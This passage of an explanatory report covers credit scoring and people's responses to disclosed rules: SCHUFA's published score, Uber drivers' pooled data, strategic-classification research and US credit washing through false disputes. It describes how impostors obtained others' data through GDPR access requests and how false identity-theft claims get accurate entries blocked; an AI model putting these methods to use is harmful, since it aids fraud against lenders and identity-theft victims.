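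Nobody needs to pool requests to reconstruct this score, because anyone can now see what earns points. Publication also tests SCHUFA's old argument for secrecy. Neither vzbv's review of complaints nor the press coverage of the new score since September mentions anyone manipulating it, but this is weak evidence that nobody does. The score is less than nine months old, and Hesse reports that it will replace the six earlier industry-specific scores only by the end of 2028. SCHUFA would be the first to notice manipulation, and someone who had succeeded would be unlikely to complain to a consumer advice centre. Several of the criteria, such as the age of a bank account, would also be slow to manipulate.

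The advice centres did receive complaints about the score itself. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (June 2026) analyses cases from March to May. The cases were chosen because they were striking, so they don't show how common the problems are. Some people's ratings fell when the system changed, although their finances had stayed the same. One man with more than 300,000 euros in available funds and no debts received 695 points. Others asked SCHUFA for reasons and received only general information about the method.

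Publishing the points also changed behaviour. People told the advice centres that they felt forced to consider the score before switching bank or phone provider, because switching could lose them points. Customers who stay with an expensive provider only to protect their score are gaming it, but this is not really the kind of manipulation SCHUFA warned about, and they lose money by doing it.

According to the German consumer finance publisher Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says that age, sex, origin and name do not count. The age of the oldest account does count, however, which matters when comparing this statement with the patterns of 2018. A 22-year-old complained to the advice centre in Saxony that the criteria treat the normal circumstances of being young as a risk.

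The published score also reveals only part of the system. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA had been selling banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025. Banks request it about 300 times a week, and some large customers can obtain further data from a pool of 40 criteria. Hesse reports that SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary in a trade magazine, defends the specialised models but not the secrecy around them. A bank can't sensibly assess a 500,000-euro mortgage in the same way as a 5,000-euro consumer loan.

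A campaign to reconstruct the mortgage score would have little data. At 300 requests a week, banks ask for about 15,600 scores a year. If each request concerned a different person, everyone asked SCHUFA for their report, and people donated those reports at the OpenSCHUFA rate of about 10%, the campaign would receive about 1,560. Realistically, it would receive far fewer. The reports may also be incomplete. Stegmüller (2026), in *SCHUFA*, reported in July that the copies people received lacked historical payment data that SCHUFA keeps for testing its new score.

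### Uber drivers compare their pay

Uber drivers got further with their requests, partly because they asked a different question. Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford worked with drivers and trade union organisers in the United Kingdom, combining the records of 258 drivers, which covered 1.5 million trips. Their 2025 paper, *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, compares the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets fares and pay for each trip instead of using fixed rates for time and distance.

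Afterwards, drivers' pay fell and Uber's median share of the fare rose from about 25 to 29 percent. Drivers also spent more time waiting for jobs. Pay became harder to predict and less equal between drivers.

Binns and colleagues did not recover the pricing algorithm, but they didn't need to, because they wanted to know what had changed and could see that from the trips. They had about 5,800 trips per driver, whereas OpenSCHUFA had one report per donor and wanted a formula. Comparing the same drivers over time also removes many differences between individuals, much as comparing two SCHUFA versions for one person does.

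The 258 drivers volunteered, and those who felt their income had dropped had more reason to join. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the algorithm's effects from those of other changes in the same period, such as the number of drivers competing for passengers. Those changes less easily explain a rise in Uber's share, because fewer passengers would reduce a driver's income without requiring Uber to keep a larger part of each fare.

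### Requests made by impostors

Pooling works because people can easily obtain their own files and share them. Easy access also helps impostors obtain other people's files. Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a company may ask for more proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. It risks leaking data if it asks for too little proof and obstructing a legal right if it asks for too much.

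In 2019, James Pavur and Casey Knerr tested whether an impostor could use access requests to obtain someone else's data, and presented the results as *GDPArrrrr* at the Black Hat security conference. With Knerr's consent, Pavur wrote to about 150 companies in her name, starting with little more than her name, email addresses and phone numbers. Of the 83 companies that held data about her, 24 percent released it without any real check. Another 39 percent demanded strong proof of identity, and 16 percent asked for proof that Pavur could easily have forged but did not. Some companies ignored the request, and a few misread it and deleted her account. The replies included her US Social Security number and passwords. An impostor could also use details from one reply to pass another company's check.

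Mariano Di Martino and colleagues at Hasselt University in Belgium ran a similar experiment in the same year, reported in *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR "Right of Access"*. They impersonated consenting people to 55 organisations, including financial firms and retailers, using public information from sources such as social media and forging evidence where necessary. Fifteen organisations handed over the full data, which included financial transactions, website visits and location history.

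The two success rates, 24 and 27 percent, are close despite the different methods. Neither study used a random sample, so the figures don't show how often an impostor would succeed across the whole economy. Pavur's attack involved only one victim and no forged documents, but a criminal might target more people or forge documents.

Di Martino and colleagues retested 40 of the organisations two years later, once the organisations had had time to act on the warnings. *Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR "Right of Access" Policies* (2022) reports that 53 percent of the previously vulnerable organisations had not corrected their procedure, and that 27 percent of those that had withstood the first attempt appeared to have weakened theirs.

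Stricter checks would stop more impostors, but they make the process harder for everyone else. SCHUFA's online account requires an electronic identity card or similar proof, which is an obstacle for some people. One man in vzbv's review wanted SCHUFA to correct how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA told him to send an official certificate of residence, which he would have had to pay for.

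## Changing one's data to fit the disclosed rules

People who learn what raises a score, whether from a refusal letter, pooled reports or a published list of points like SCHUFA's, can change their data to match. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides the standard model of this behaviour. Its opening example is school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, so parents who know that the number counts can buy books that nobody reads, and the number no longer predicts success.

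In the model, the decision-maker first publishes a rule *f*, which gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. Each person then moves from their true data *x* to whichever *x′* gives the highest value of

*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*)

where *c* is the cost of moving. Staying put costs nothing, so people move only if they can turn a refusal into an acceptance for less than the acceptance is worth, and they go no further than they must. The decision-maker anticipates this and looks for the rule that will give the most correct decisions about people's original data after everyone has moved.

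### What a higher cut-off costs

Suppose that applicants with a true score of 600 or more will repay a loan and the rest won't. Acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant and each extra point costs 0.01, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 100 points if that gets them accepted. Assume for now that the extra points come purely from gaming, such as moving credit card debt to a brother's card for a week.

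Suppose applicants can raise their scores by up to 100 points, and only those with a true score of at least 600 will repay a loan. If the bank publishes a cut-off of 600, everyone with a true score of at least 500 gets a loan, including people who won't repay. If it raises the cut-off to 700, people with true scores below 600 give up because they can't reach it. Everyone else still can, so the bank's decisions are correct again.

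| True score | Will repay? | Cut-off 600 | Cut-off 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | No | Gains 50 points, pays 0.5, accepted | Stays put, refused |
| 650 | Yes | Accepted, pays nothing | Gains 50 points, pays 0.5, accepted |
| 750 | Yes | Accepted, pays nothing | Accepted, pays nothing |

The applicant at 650 bears the burden of the bank's accuracy. She would have repaid anyway, but she now has to spend half of what the loan is worth to her to look like someone with 700 points. If she is unwilling to do that on principle, or doesn't know how, the bank refuses her.

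*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that good applicants must bear to be accepted. The paper starts from the cut-off that would be best if nobody gamed, here 600, and proves that any cut-off that is more accurate when applicants do game also raises the social burden. The proof assumes that the cost rises with how good a borrower an applicant tries to look, and that looking like a worse one costs nothing.

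Decision-makers can still choose how far to raise the cut-off. If true scores are spread evenly between 500 and 800, the bank gets a third of its decisions wrong at a cut-off of 600, a sixth at 650 and none at 700. The average burden on a good applicant is zero at 600, about 0.06 at 650 and 0.25 at 700. Raising the cut-off by the first 50 points therefore halves the errors and imposes a quarter of the full burden. Milli and colleagues think that the right cut-off will often lie between the extremes. They give the example of an aid organisation after a disaster, which can't waste supplies on people who game its rule but also shouldn't make victims work to prove their need. A bank has less reason to choose a cut-off in between, since its applicants bear the burden.

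Anticipating how people will change their data can also be computationally hard. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get close to the best achievable accuracy when the cost of changing has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. They proved that no efficient method exists for costs in general unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

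### When moving costs some people more

The worked example gives everyone the same costs, but a person with savings can clear a card balance for a few days more easily than a person without. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies two groups that face different costs and a decision-maker that must apply one rule to both.

Suppose raising a score by one point costs members of group A 0.01 and members of group B 0.02. Members of A will then raise their scores by up to 100 points and members of B by only up to 50. The perfect cut-off would be 700 for A and 650 for B. At a single cut-off of 675, the bank accepts people in A with true scores from 575 to 599, who won't repay, and refuses people in B with true scores from 600 to 624, who would. At 650 the only errors are wrongful acceptances in A, and at 700 they are wrongful refusals in B. Hu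 and colleagues prove that, in general, every sensible cut-off wrongly accepts some of the group with low costs, wrongly refuses some of the group with high costs, or does both.

Paying part of group B's costs is an obvious remedy that can backfire. If the two groups are equally large and their scores evenly spread, the bank makes the same number of errors at any cut-off between 650 and 700, so suppose it has chosen 650. A subsidy now halves B's cost to 0.01 a point. Both groups can then move 100 points, so the bank raises the cut-off to 700, which gives perfect decisions. A member of B with a true score of 640 used to pay 0.2 for ten points and now pays 0.6 for sixty. No one in group B is better off, everyone in group A with a true score below 700 who used to get a loan is worse off, and only the bank gains. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist, but not that they are typical.

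Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that, among people who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the cut-off to guard against gaming therefore burdens creditworthy Black applicants more than creditworthy white ones, and the gap widens as the cut-off rises. The study used real scores but assumed the cost of gaining a point, without measuring what borrowers actually spend to raise their scores.

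### Telling gaming from improvement

The example so far has assumed that applicants raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Suppose instead that they raise their scores by paying off debt, and that having less debt makes them more likely to repay. An applicant who goes from 550 to 600 is then a good borrower. The bank is right to accept her at a cut-off of 600, and a cut-off of 700 would exclude her needlessly. A defence against gaming can therefore exclude people who have become better borrowers.

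Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish gaming, which leaves the outcome unchanged, from improvement, which causes a better outcome. By their definition, a rule encourages improvement if the average outcome across a population is higher after people respond to the rule than before.

Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may be more inclined to contribute. Skill and contributions go together in both cases, so the company's records would look the same. But when applicants learn what the company rewards, it gets better programmers only in the first case.

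A bank has the same difficulty. Its past loans may show that people with little card debt repay more often. Debt might strain people's budgets, or careful people might both borrow less and repay more often. To find out, the bank would need something like an experiment in which it helps randomly chosen customers clear their debt and compares their repayments with everyone else's. Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure that reliably produced rules that encourage improvement could also be used to discover which features cause which, so designing such rules is at least as hard as working out the causes.

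Whether a disclosed rule encourages real improvement depends as much on how easy each way of meeting it is as on whether its features cause the outcome. A coding test score reflects skill without producing it, but a company that rewards the score will get more skilled applicants if studying is the easiest way to raise it. It won't if buying the answers is easier.

The term *gaming* also shouldn't be taken as a judgment of the person, though it sounds like one. In the table above, the applicant at 650 games a cut-off of 700 and gets the correct decision. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that people usually judge gaming from the viewpoint of whoever runs the system, and they cite Burrell and colleagues, who argue that it can be a legitimate way to gain some control over a rule.

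People who could improve may still prefer to manipulate their data. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models a choice between improvement, which takes more effort but always works, and manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail. In this model, people just below the cut-off choose manipulation. This is awkward for anyone who writes refusal letters, because they are also the people whose counterfactual explanations list the smallest changes.

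### Explanations as instructions

If a bank tells Marta that she would have got the loan with 4,000 euros less card debt, it is describing its model, but she may well take this as advice. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) ask which explanations a decision-maker should give if people are going to act on them. In their model, each refused person receives one counterfactual, knows nothing else about the rule, and follows the suggestion if the benefit of acceptance is at least as great as the burden of the change.

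The explanation that is best for the bank is often not the easiest for the applicant to act on. Suppose Marta could get the loan by paying off either 4,000 or 7,000 euros of debt. On a scale where the loan is worth 1 to her, the burden of paying is 0.3 for the smaller amount and 0.8 for the larger, so she would accept either. Paying off 7,000 euros makes her more likely to repay the loan, so the bank tells her only about that option. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend this on the grounds that the larger change is likely to leave her better off in the long run. That may be true of debt, but Marta asked why the bank refused her. An answer chosen to steer her makes her seem further from acceptance than she was, and she would want to know how close she was if she meant to contest the decision.

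They also limit how many different counterfactuals the bank gives, to make the rule harder to copy. Finding the best set within this limit is computationally hard, but adding explanations one at a time, always choosing the one that helps the bank most, gets at least 63 percent of the best possible result. However, they assume that people who change their data become as likely to repay as those who had such data all along, which a bank can't take for granted.

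Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *To Give or Not to Give?* Refused applicants in their model can either follow the bank's advice or copy the data of someone the bank has accepted or advised, perhaps found on an online forum. The counterfactual given as advice is especially useful to copy because it lies close to the decision boundary. In simulations with data on bar exams, incomes and German loans, when the bank advised more of the refused applicants, a smaller share generally followed the advice and a larger share copied. A bank seeking only to maximise profit would therefore often withhold advice from most of them, and this would often harm disadvantaged groups most.

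This depends heavily on the bank being unable to tell a true report from a false one. But a bank can check a salary against a payslip, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it might limit its advice to people whose data are harder to fake.

They also recommend subsidies. The apparent conflict with the earlier result arises because their subsidy lowers only the cost of real improvement and the bank's rule stays the same, whereas the bank in the earlier model responds to a subsidy by raising the cut-off. Even with a fixed rule, small subsidies sometimes widened the gap between groups, because only people whose costs were already low could use them.

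### When people follow an explanation and lose

People can also lose money by following an explanation that is accurate only within a limited range. Suppose that a car insurer tells a customer who drives 15,000 kilometres a year that every 1,000 kilometres less would lower her premium by 20 euros. This is true at first, but the premium stops falling below 13,000 kilometres. She drives 10,000 kilometres less, expecting to save 200 euros, and spends 150 euros on train tickets. Her premium falls by only 40 euros, which is less than she spent on the tickets.

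Vo, Chau and colleagues (*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, 2026) call a response non-harmful if it leaves the person at least as well off as doing nothing. They prove that an explanation that gives people a simplified version of the model must never overstate what they would gain from a change if it is to be safe for everyone, however hard it is for them to change their data. Popular methods don't guarantee this. LIME, for example, is a widely used tool that approximates a model near one person's data with a simple weighted sum. In a simulation with 100 people, it led 95 to make themselves worse off. A more precise approximation that also captured the model's curve near the person's data led 49 to do so.

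Explanations that recommended a specific change and stated the result misled nobody, even when the researchers generated the recommendations at random. This is true almost by definition, because a customer who is told "drive 13,000 kilometres and pay 40 euros less" can compare the 40 euros with the 30 euros they would spend on train tickets. The simulated people also tried only the recommended change, and the model stayed the same until they had made it. If a real insurer recalculates its prices in the meantime, a customer can still lose money. A change that leaves customers no worse off can also be a way of gaming the system at the insurer's expense.

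*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) found that real people make another kind of mistake. In its online study, 100 participants each had to advise a relative who was applying to college and had ten hours to prepare. A bar chart showed how much weight an AI system gave to each part of the application. Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5 and each hour after that by 1.

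When the parts had similar weights, 21 of 27 participants found the best plan with two parts and 14 of 25 with four. With clearly unequal weights, only 5 of 24 found it with two parts and 1 of 24 with four. The best plan for the two unequal parts was eight hours on the CV and two on the cover letter, because the CV counted for so much that even an hour that added 2.5 points to it was worth more than an hour that added 5 points to the cover letter. On average, participants spent about two hours too few on the most important part when there were two parts, and about four too few when there were four.

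Participants had trouble using the explanations, even though these were complete and truthful. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to people underrating large weights and overrating small ones, though the task's awkward arithmetic could account for some of the errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues also show that a firm, such as a lender, can do worse with people who misjudge its rule than with people who game it perfectly, because qualified applicants may be the ones who stop short of the cut-off. People who ask a chatbot what to do may respond in yet another way. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) models this by having language models advise simulated applicants on how to divide their effort.

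### Whether to publish the rule

Decision-makers often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming, and the worked example shows why. With a public cut-off of 600, the bank lends to everyone from 500 upwards. If nobody knew that there was a score, nobody would game it, and the bank could keep its cut-off at 600 without burdening honest applicants. Both would be better off than with a public cut-off of 700, provided the secrecy held.

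Secrecy about the rules rarely holds completely. Hardt and colleagues wrote that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", since rules leak and people can infer them from decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study what happens when people respond to a rule they have had to guess. They define the price of opacity as the decision-maker's error rate when people respond to their guess minus its error rate when people respond to the published rule.

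Suppose that the bank has raised its cut-off to 700 to allow for gaming but keeps the number secret, and applicants conclude from their friends' experience that it is 660. Those with scores between 660 and 699 assume they qualify and do nothing, while those between 600 and 659 raise their scores only to 660. The bank refuses both groups, although all of them would have repaid and would have raised their scores to 700 had they known the cut-off. A guess that was 40 points too low causes errors across a 100-point range, because people raise their scores only as far as the cut-off they believe in. Secrecy can also reduce errors, which makes the price of opacity negative. If the bank had left its cut-off at 600 and applicants had guessed 560, nobody below 600 would have raised their score enough to be accepted, and every decision would have been correct.

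Ghalme and colleagues also ran experiments on a large set of loan requests and found that keeping the decision rule secret could make decisions considerably less accurate. Secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. A bank might not notice this harm, because well-connected applicants would still get loans.

People may also know last year's rule, for example when universities publish past admission cut-offs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that applicants respond to an average of past rules in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. They show that hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), or ten if γ is 0.9. This is a worst case in which an adversary chooses who applies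 next, so it doesn't show how often secrecy backfires.

A decision-maker can also release part of the rule. Suppose applicants think the cut-off is equally likely to be 700 or 800. An applicant with a true score of 620 won't pay 0.8 to reach 700 for an even chance of a loan. If the bank rules out 800, she will, but an applicant at 590 still won't, because 110 points cost more than the loan is worth. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that releasing some information can raise accuracy by helping qualified people more than unqualified ones, even though it makes manipulation easier.

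Publishing a hiring rule can also benefit the firm that uses it. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that wants to hire talented people and looks at two features. One, such as training, makes people more productive and is easier for talented people to acquire. The other, such as a particular hobby, is more common among talented people but doesn't make them more productive, and anyone can easily fake it. While the rule is secret, talented applicants can rely partly on their hobby to stand out, so they train less. Once the firm publishes the rule, everyone claims the hobby, so talented people have to train more to stand out. If training raises productivity enough, the firm ends up with better staff.

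The firm can therefore gain from openness even when the fakeable feature had been a good predictor. But in most cases where the firm prefers to publish, applicants would prefer secrecy, because they have to spend more to get the same job. Wang and colleagues also find conditions in which both sides gain.

Much of the disagreement arises from different assumptions about what the published rule rewards. Chen and colleagues assume that people can fake anything without detection, while Wang and colleagues assume that one feature really does make people better at the job. A bank that relies on verified income risks little by disclosing it. A bank that relies on the number of open accounts risks more, and may also be using a poor measure. Keeping the rule secret would only delay the problem until enough applicants had compared their letters.

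### Known rules in practice

Nearly all of this work consists of proofs and simulations. The limited field evidence confirms that people respond to rules, including rules that nobody has officially disclosed. Milli and colleagues mention that even creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines to raise their scores, and that self-published romance authors used private chat groups to swap tips on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

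The clearest US case is paying to benefit from a stranger's credit history. Cardholders can add someone else to their card as an authorised user, and the card's record may then appear in that person's credit file. Families have long done this for spouses and children. In the 2000s, companies began to sell strangers a place on cards with long, clean records. This was gaming in the strict sense, because the buyers never needed to use the card and their own habits didn't change.

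In 2007 Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, announced that its next formula, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. That would have stopped the trade, but it would also have lowered the scores of people, many of them married women, whose credit history consisted largely of a card they really shared. US credit rules require lenders that consider credit history to take account of accounts that spouses share. In 2008 the company reversed its decision, and FICO 08 counts these accounts, with an adjustment meant to reduce the benefit of rented ones. Like the higher cut-off in the worked example, the first plan would have hurt honest people in order to prevent gaming. The second tries to detect the gaming itself, which is harder and never fully succeeds. Keeping the formula secret didn't prevent the trade, because sellers needed to know only that a long, clean record helped.

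*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) examines a poverty score that determined who could receive social benefits in Colombia. It reports that after local officials learned how the score worked, an abrupt jump appeared in the number of households exactly at the eligibility threshold. The jump was larger in municipalities with closely fought elections, which suggests that politicians were involved and that hiding the formula only from applicants would not have stopped them.

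## False disputes that remove accurate data

A borrower who games her score by moving a debt to a relative's card has to actually move the debt, but a false dispute changes only the record. It removes an accurate entry from the file that lenders use and leaves her debts and habits as they were. In the loan formula, her true data *x* stay the same and her recorded data *x̃* become wrong, so even a perfect model would misjudge her.

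The best-documented case is US credit reporting, where the dispute rules that protect people from errors can also help a debtor hide a real default.

### How a dispute removes an entry

Suppose Dana, an American borrower, defaulted on a card debt two years ago and tells a credit bureau that its entry for the default is wrong. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the bureau has five business days to pass the dispute to the lender that reported the default. It usually has 30 days to finish the investigation, which can be extended to 45 if Dana sends relevant information during that time. If the lender confirms the debt, the entry stays. If the lender doesn't reply or can no longer find the paperwork, the bureau must delete or modify the entry even if it is true. The lender can have a deleted entry restored by certifying that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau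 must then tell Dana.

The law puts this burden on companies because Dana could hardly prove she never borrowed from a bank she had never heard of. The law also lets a credit bureau delete a disputed entry without first asking the lender about it, and a bureau that does so within three business days can skip some of the usual notices. With millions of disputes to process, a bureau may save money by deleting accurate entries.

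A claim of identity theft works faster than an ordinary dispute. Under the U.S. Code's *Block of information resulting from identity theft* (2024), the credit bureau must block an entry within four business days of receiving proof of the consumer's identity, a copy of an identity theft report, a list of the entries concerned and a statement that the transactions were not the consumer's. The entry disappears before the lender has confirmed anything, whereas in an ordinary dispute it normally stays in the file during the check. The block comes first because a real victim could lose a home or a job while waiting. The credit bureau may refuse or lift the block if it reasonably determines that the consumer misrepresented the facts or received the money or goods.

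Suppose Dana's estimated probability of repayment is 0.82 with the default in her file and 0.93 without it, and that 0.82 is correct. Once the default is removed, a bank with a cut-off of 0.90 lends to her. If it lends to 100 people like her, it expects 7 of them to default, but about 18 will.

This practice is called credit washing, which SentiLink, a company that sells fraud detection to lenders, defines as falsely claiming identity theft to have negative entries removed, whether the claim is made by the consumer or by a credit repair company. Credit repair companies can legally charge people for help with disputes, but some have turned to fraud. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection authority, obtained an injunction against Turbo Solutions, a Texas firm trading as Alex Miller Credit Repair, which it accused of filing fake identity theft reports to explain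 negative entries. The IRS's *Georgia man sentenced to five years in federal prison for tax fraud* describes a firm that sent form letters blaming identity theft or fraud for every negative entry in its customers' files.

Customers don't always know what a credit repair company does in their name. Lassen News' *FTC stops sprawling credit repair scheme that scammed consumers* describes a group of firms that took in nearly 200 million dollars. According to the FTC, they disputed legitimate debts and in some cases filed false identity theft reports without telling the customers. The person named on a false report may therefore also be a victim of the scheme. Techlicious, which names the group's main brand as Credit Glory, adds that it charged people several hundred dollars before doing any work, which is illegal for credit repair companies.

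### The power to dismiss a dispute

A credit bureau may stop investigating a dispute if it reasonably determines that the dispute is "frivolous or irrelevant", for example because the consumer hasn't supplied enough information. It must then notify the consumer within five business days, give its reasons and list the information it needs. Until 1996, the law stated that contradictory information in a file was not enough, by itself, to make a dispute frivolous.

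Lenders have a narrower power to reject disputes as frivolous, which applies when a consumer complains to them directly. According to the government's answer page for bank customers, *What is a frivolous or irrelevant dispute?*, this covers disputes that contain too little information or substantially repeat one the lender has already dealt with. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that lenders have no such discretion over disputes that a credit bureau forwards to them and must investigate them.

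This makes the credit bureau the main filter, and it has little evidence to work with. Dana, in her false letter, and a genuine victim both write that the debt belongs to someone else, and both may copy the same wording from the internet. Credit bureaus therefore look for signs that a credit repair company wrote the letter, but these signs don't show whether the debt is real.

Suppose a credit bureau receives 1,000 disputes, 800 of them false, and its filter dismisses 90 percent of the false ones and 30 percent of the true ones. The filter then dismisses 720 false disputes and 60 true ones. The bureau can report that 92 percent of its dismissals were right, although 30 percent of the people with a genuine error got no investigation.

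### Five million complaints

Consumers can also complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance. It forwards each complaint to the company, which should answer within 15 days, or 60 if it needs longer. The company records whether it gave relief, such as a corrected file, or only an explanation. Because a regulator sees the answer, a complaint can put more pressure on a credit bureau than a letter.

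The CFPB received more than 150,000 complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. The three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin, reports that complaints rose from about 70,000 a month in January 2023 to over 460,000 in October 2025.

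The CFPB attributes the rise in complaints to several overlapping causes, which include credit repair companies that use its complaint process as a business tool, influencers who urge their followers to complain, AI tools that file for people, and new firms that dispute accurate entries to raise scores. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) also gives some less suspicious causes. More people were using the process, returning more often, and filing more complaints in each session.

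The number of complaints can exceed the number of people complaining, because consumers can name up to four companies in one session and the CFPB sends each company a separate complaint. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 5.1 million complaints about the three national credit bureaus in 2025. If each person had complained once about all three, those complaints would have come from 1.7 million people.

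The best outside evidence of mass filing comes from a blog for the fraud-prevention industry, which is an interested party. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026) compares 3.8 million complaint texts the CFPB published. It reports that 43 percent were word-for-word copies of at least one other text, and that the share rose from 3.2 percent in 2015 to 59.3 percent in 2025.

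That percentage probably overstates the problem, because a person who complains about three credit bureaus in one session may produce three identical texts. Such repeats can't explain the 204 texts that each appeared at least 1,000 times and together make up nearly 887,000 complaints. Templates are certainly common, but people may use them to dispute genuine errors. Credit bureaus also use templates, and the CFPB found replies that were identical or nearly identical to more than 1,000 others.

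The blog also reports that companies closed 45.8 percent of template complaints with non-monetary relief, compared with 20.6 percent of complaints in general, and concludes that templates work. The comparison is unfair if the general figure covers every kind of complaint, because most templates concern credit reports. In 2025, companies gave non-monetary relief in 40 percent of credit-reporting complaints but only 3 percent of mortgage complaints.

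### People whose files are wrong

Many credit files do contain errors. *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses*, published in June 2026 by the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for low-income consumers, cites a 2013 FTC study that found a verified error in the files of one consumer in five. For one in 20, the error was serious enough to lead to a refusal or a higher price. The center says *Consumer Reports* found similar shares in 2021 and 2024.

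If 200 million people have credit files, one in 20 is 10 million people, about twice the number of complaints about the national credit bureaus in 2025. Genuine errors could account for all five million complaints. But a rise in errors can't explain the growth in complaints, since nothing suggests that errors became more than thirty times as common after 2019. Some of the growth may come from people who had errors all along and only recently learned how to complain.

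Credit bureaus investigate most disputes quickly and by machine. According to the National Consumer Law Center, they typically reduce a dispute to a two- or three-digit code, send it to the lender and accept whatever the lender answers. ProPublica (2026), an investigative newsroom, reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million entries. Handling every entry by hand would have left each worker about half a minute per entry. TransUnion says it has hired more people since then.

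Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, lost about 85 credit score points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. She disputed the entry twice with the credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three replied that they had verified the debt, without addressing her documents. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the manager of the loan account confirming that she wasn't responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the request had not come from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

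A credit bureau can also err by deleting too much. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, told ProPublica that his ten-year mortgage history had disappeared from his file and that the credit bureaus refused to restore it. Lenders then turned him down because he didn't have enough years of credit.

### Why total relief rose while Experian's rate collapsed

ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in summer 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's relief to consumers mostly kept up with the rising number of complaints.

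The total number of complaints closed with relief still rose from 1.3 million to 2.1 million, because it depends on the number of complaints as well as the rates. The table below divides complaints equally among three credit bureaus. The first has rates like Experian's, and the other two bureaus' rates are invented to make the totals match the CFPB's.

| Credit bureau | Year 1: complaints | Year 1: relief | Year 2: complaints | Year 2: relief |
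|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800,000 | 160,000 (20%) | 1,700,000 | 17,000 (1%) |
| B | 800,000 | 560,000 (70%) | 1,700,000 | 850,000 (50%) |
| C | 800,000 | 576,000 (72%) | 1,700,000 | 1,224,000 (72%) |
| All | 2,400,000 | 1,296,000 (54%) | 5,100,000 | 2,091,000 (41%) |

Total relief rises by 61 percent, although two of the three rates fall and the third stays the same. A regulator can therefore truthfully report record relief even though a complaint to credit bureau A has become almost useless.

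The credit bureaus attribute the lower rates to illegitimate complaints, many of them from credit repair companies. But Equifax faced the same surge in complaints without a similar decline, and consumers often send the same complaint to all three bureaus. ProPublica found a Texan who reported a fraudulent account to each of them and got relief only from Equifax. Equifax had settled with the CFPB in January 2025, paying $15 million and agreeing to improve how it handles disputes. Weeks later, the new administration took control of the CFPB and ordered it to stop nearly all its work. It later dropped enforcement actions, including one against TransUnion. The timing suggests that fear of the regulator affected how the bureaus handled complaints.

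Equifax's high rate isn't proof of accuracy either. A company under a regulator's supervision has good reason to delete anything a consumer disputes, including true defaults. Nobody can tell without checking individual complaints whether Equifax granted too many or Experian too few.

Companies also apply the labels differently, and the CFPB learned that they had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected the consumer of fraud. One national credit bureau, which the CFPB doesn't name, accounted for more than 90 percent of these. If consumers often complain to all three national bureaus, this share probably reflects that bureau's own test for fraud more than the behaviour of the people who complained. According to ProPublica, the CFPB and a House subcommittee had earlier found that the credit bureaus' systems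 for spotting third parties were too broad and dismissed legitimate concerns.

### The CFPB's changes in 2026

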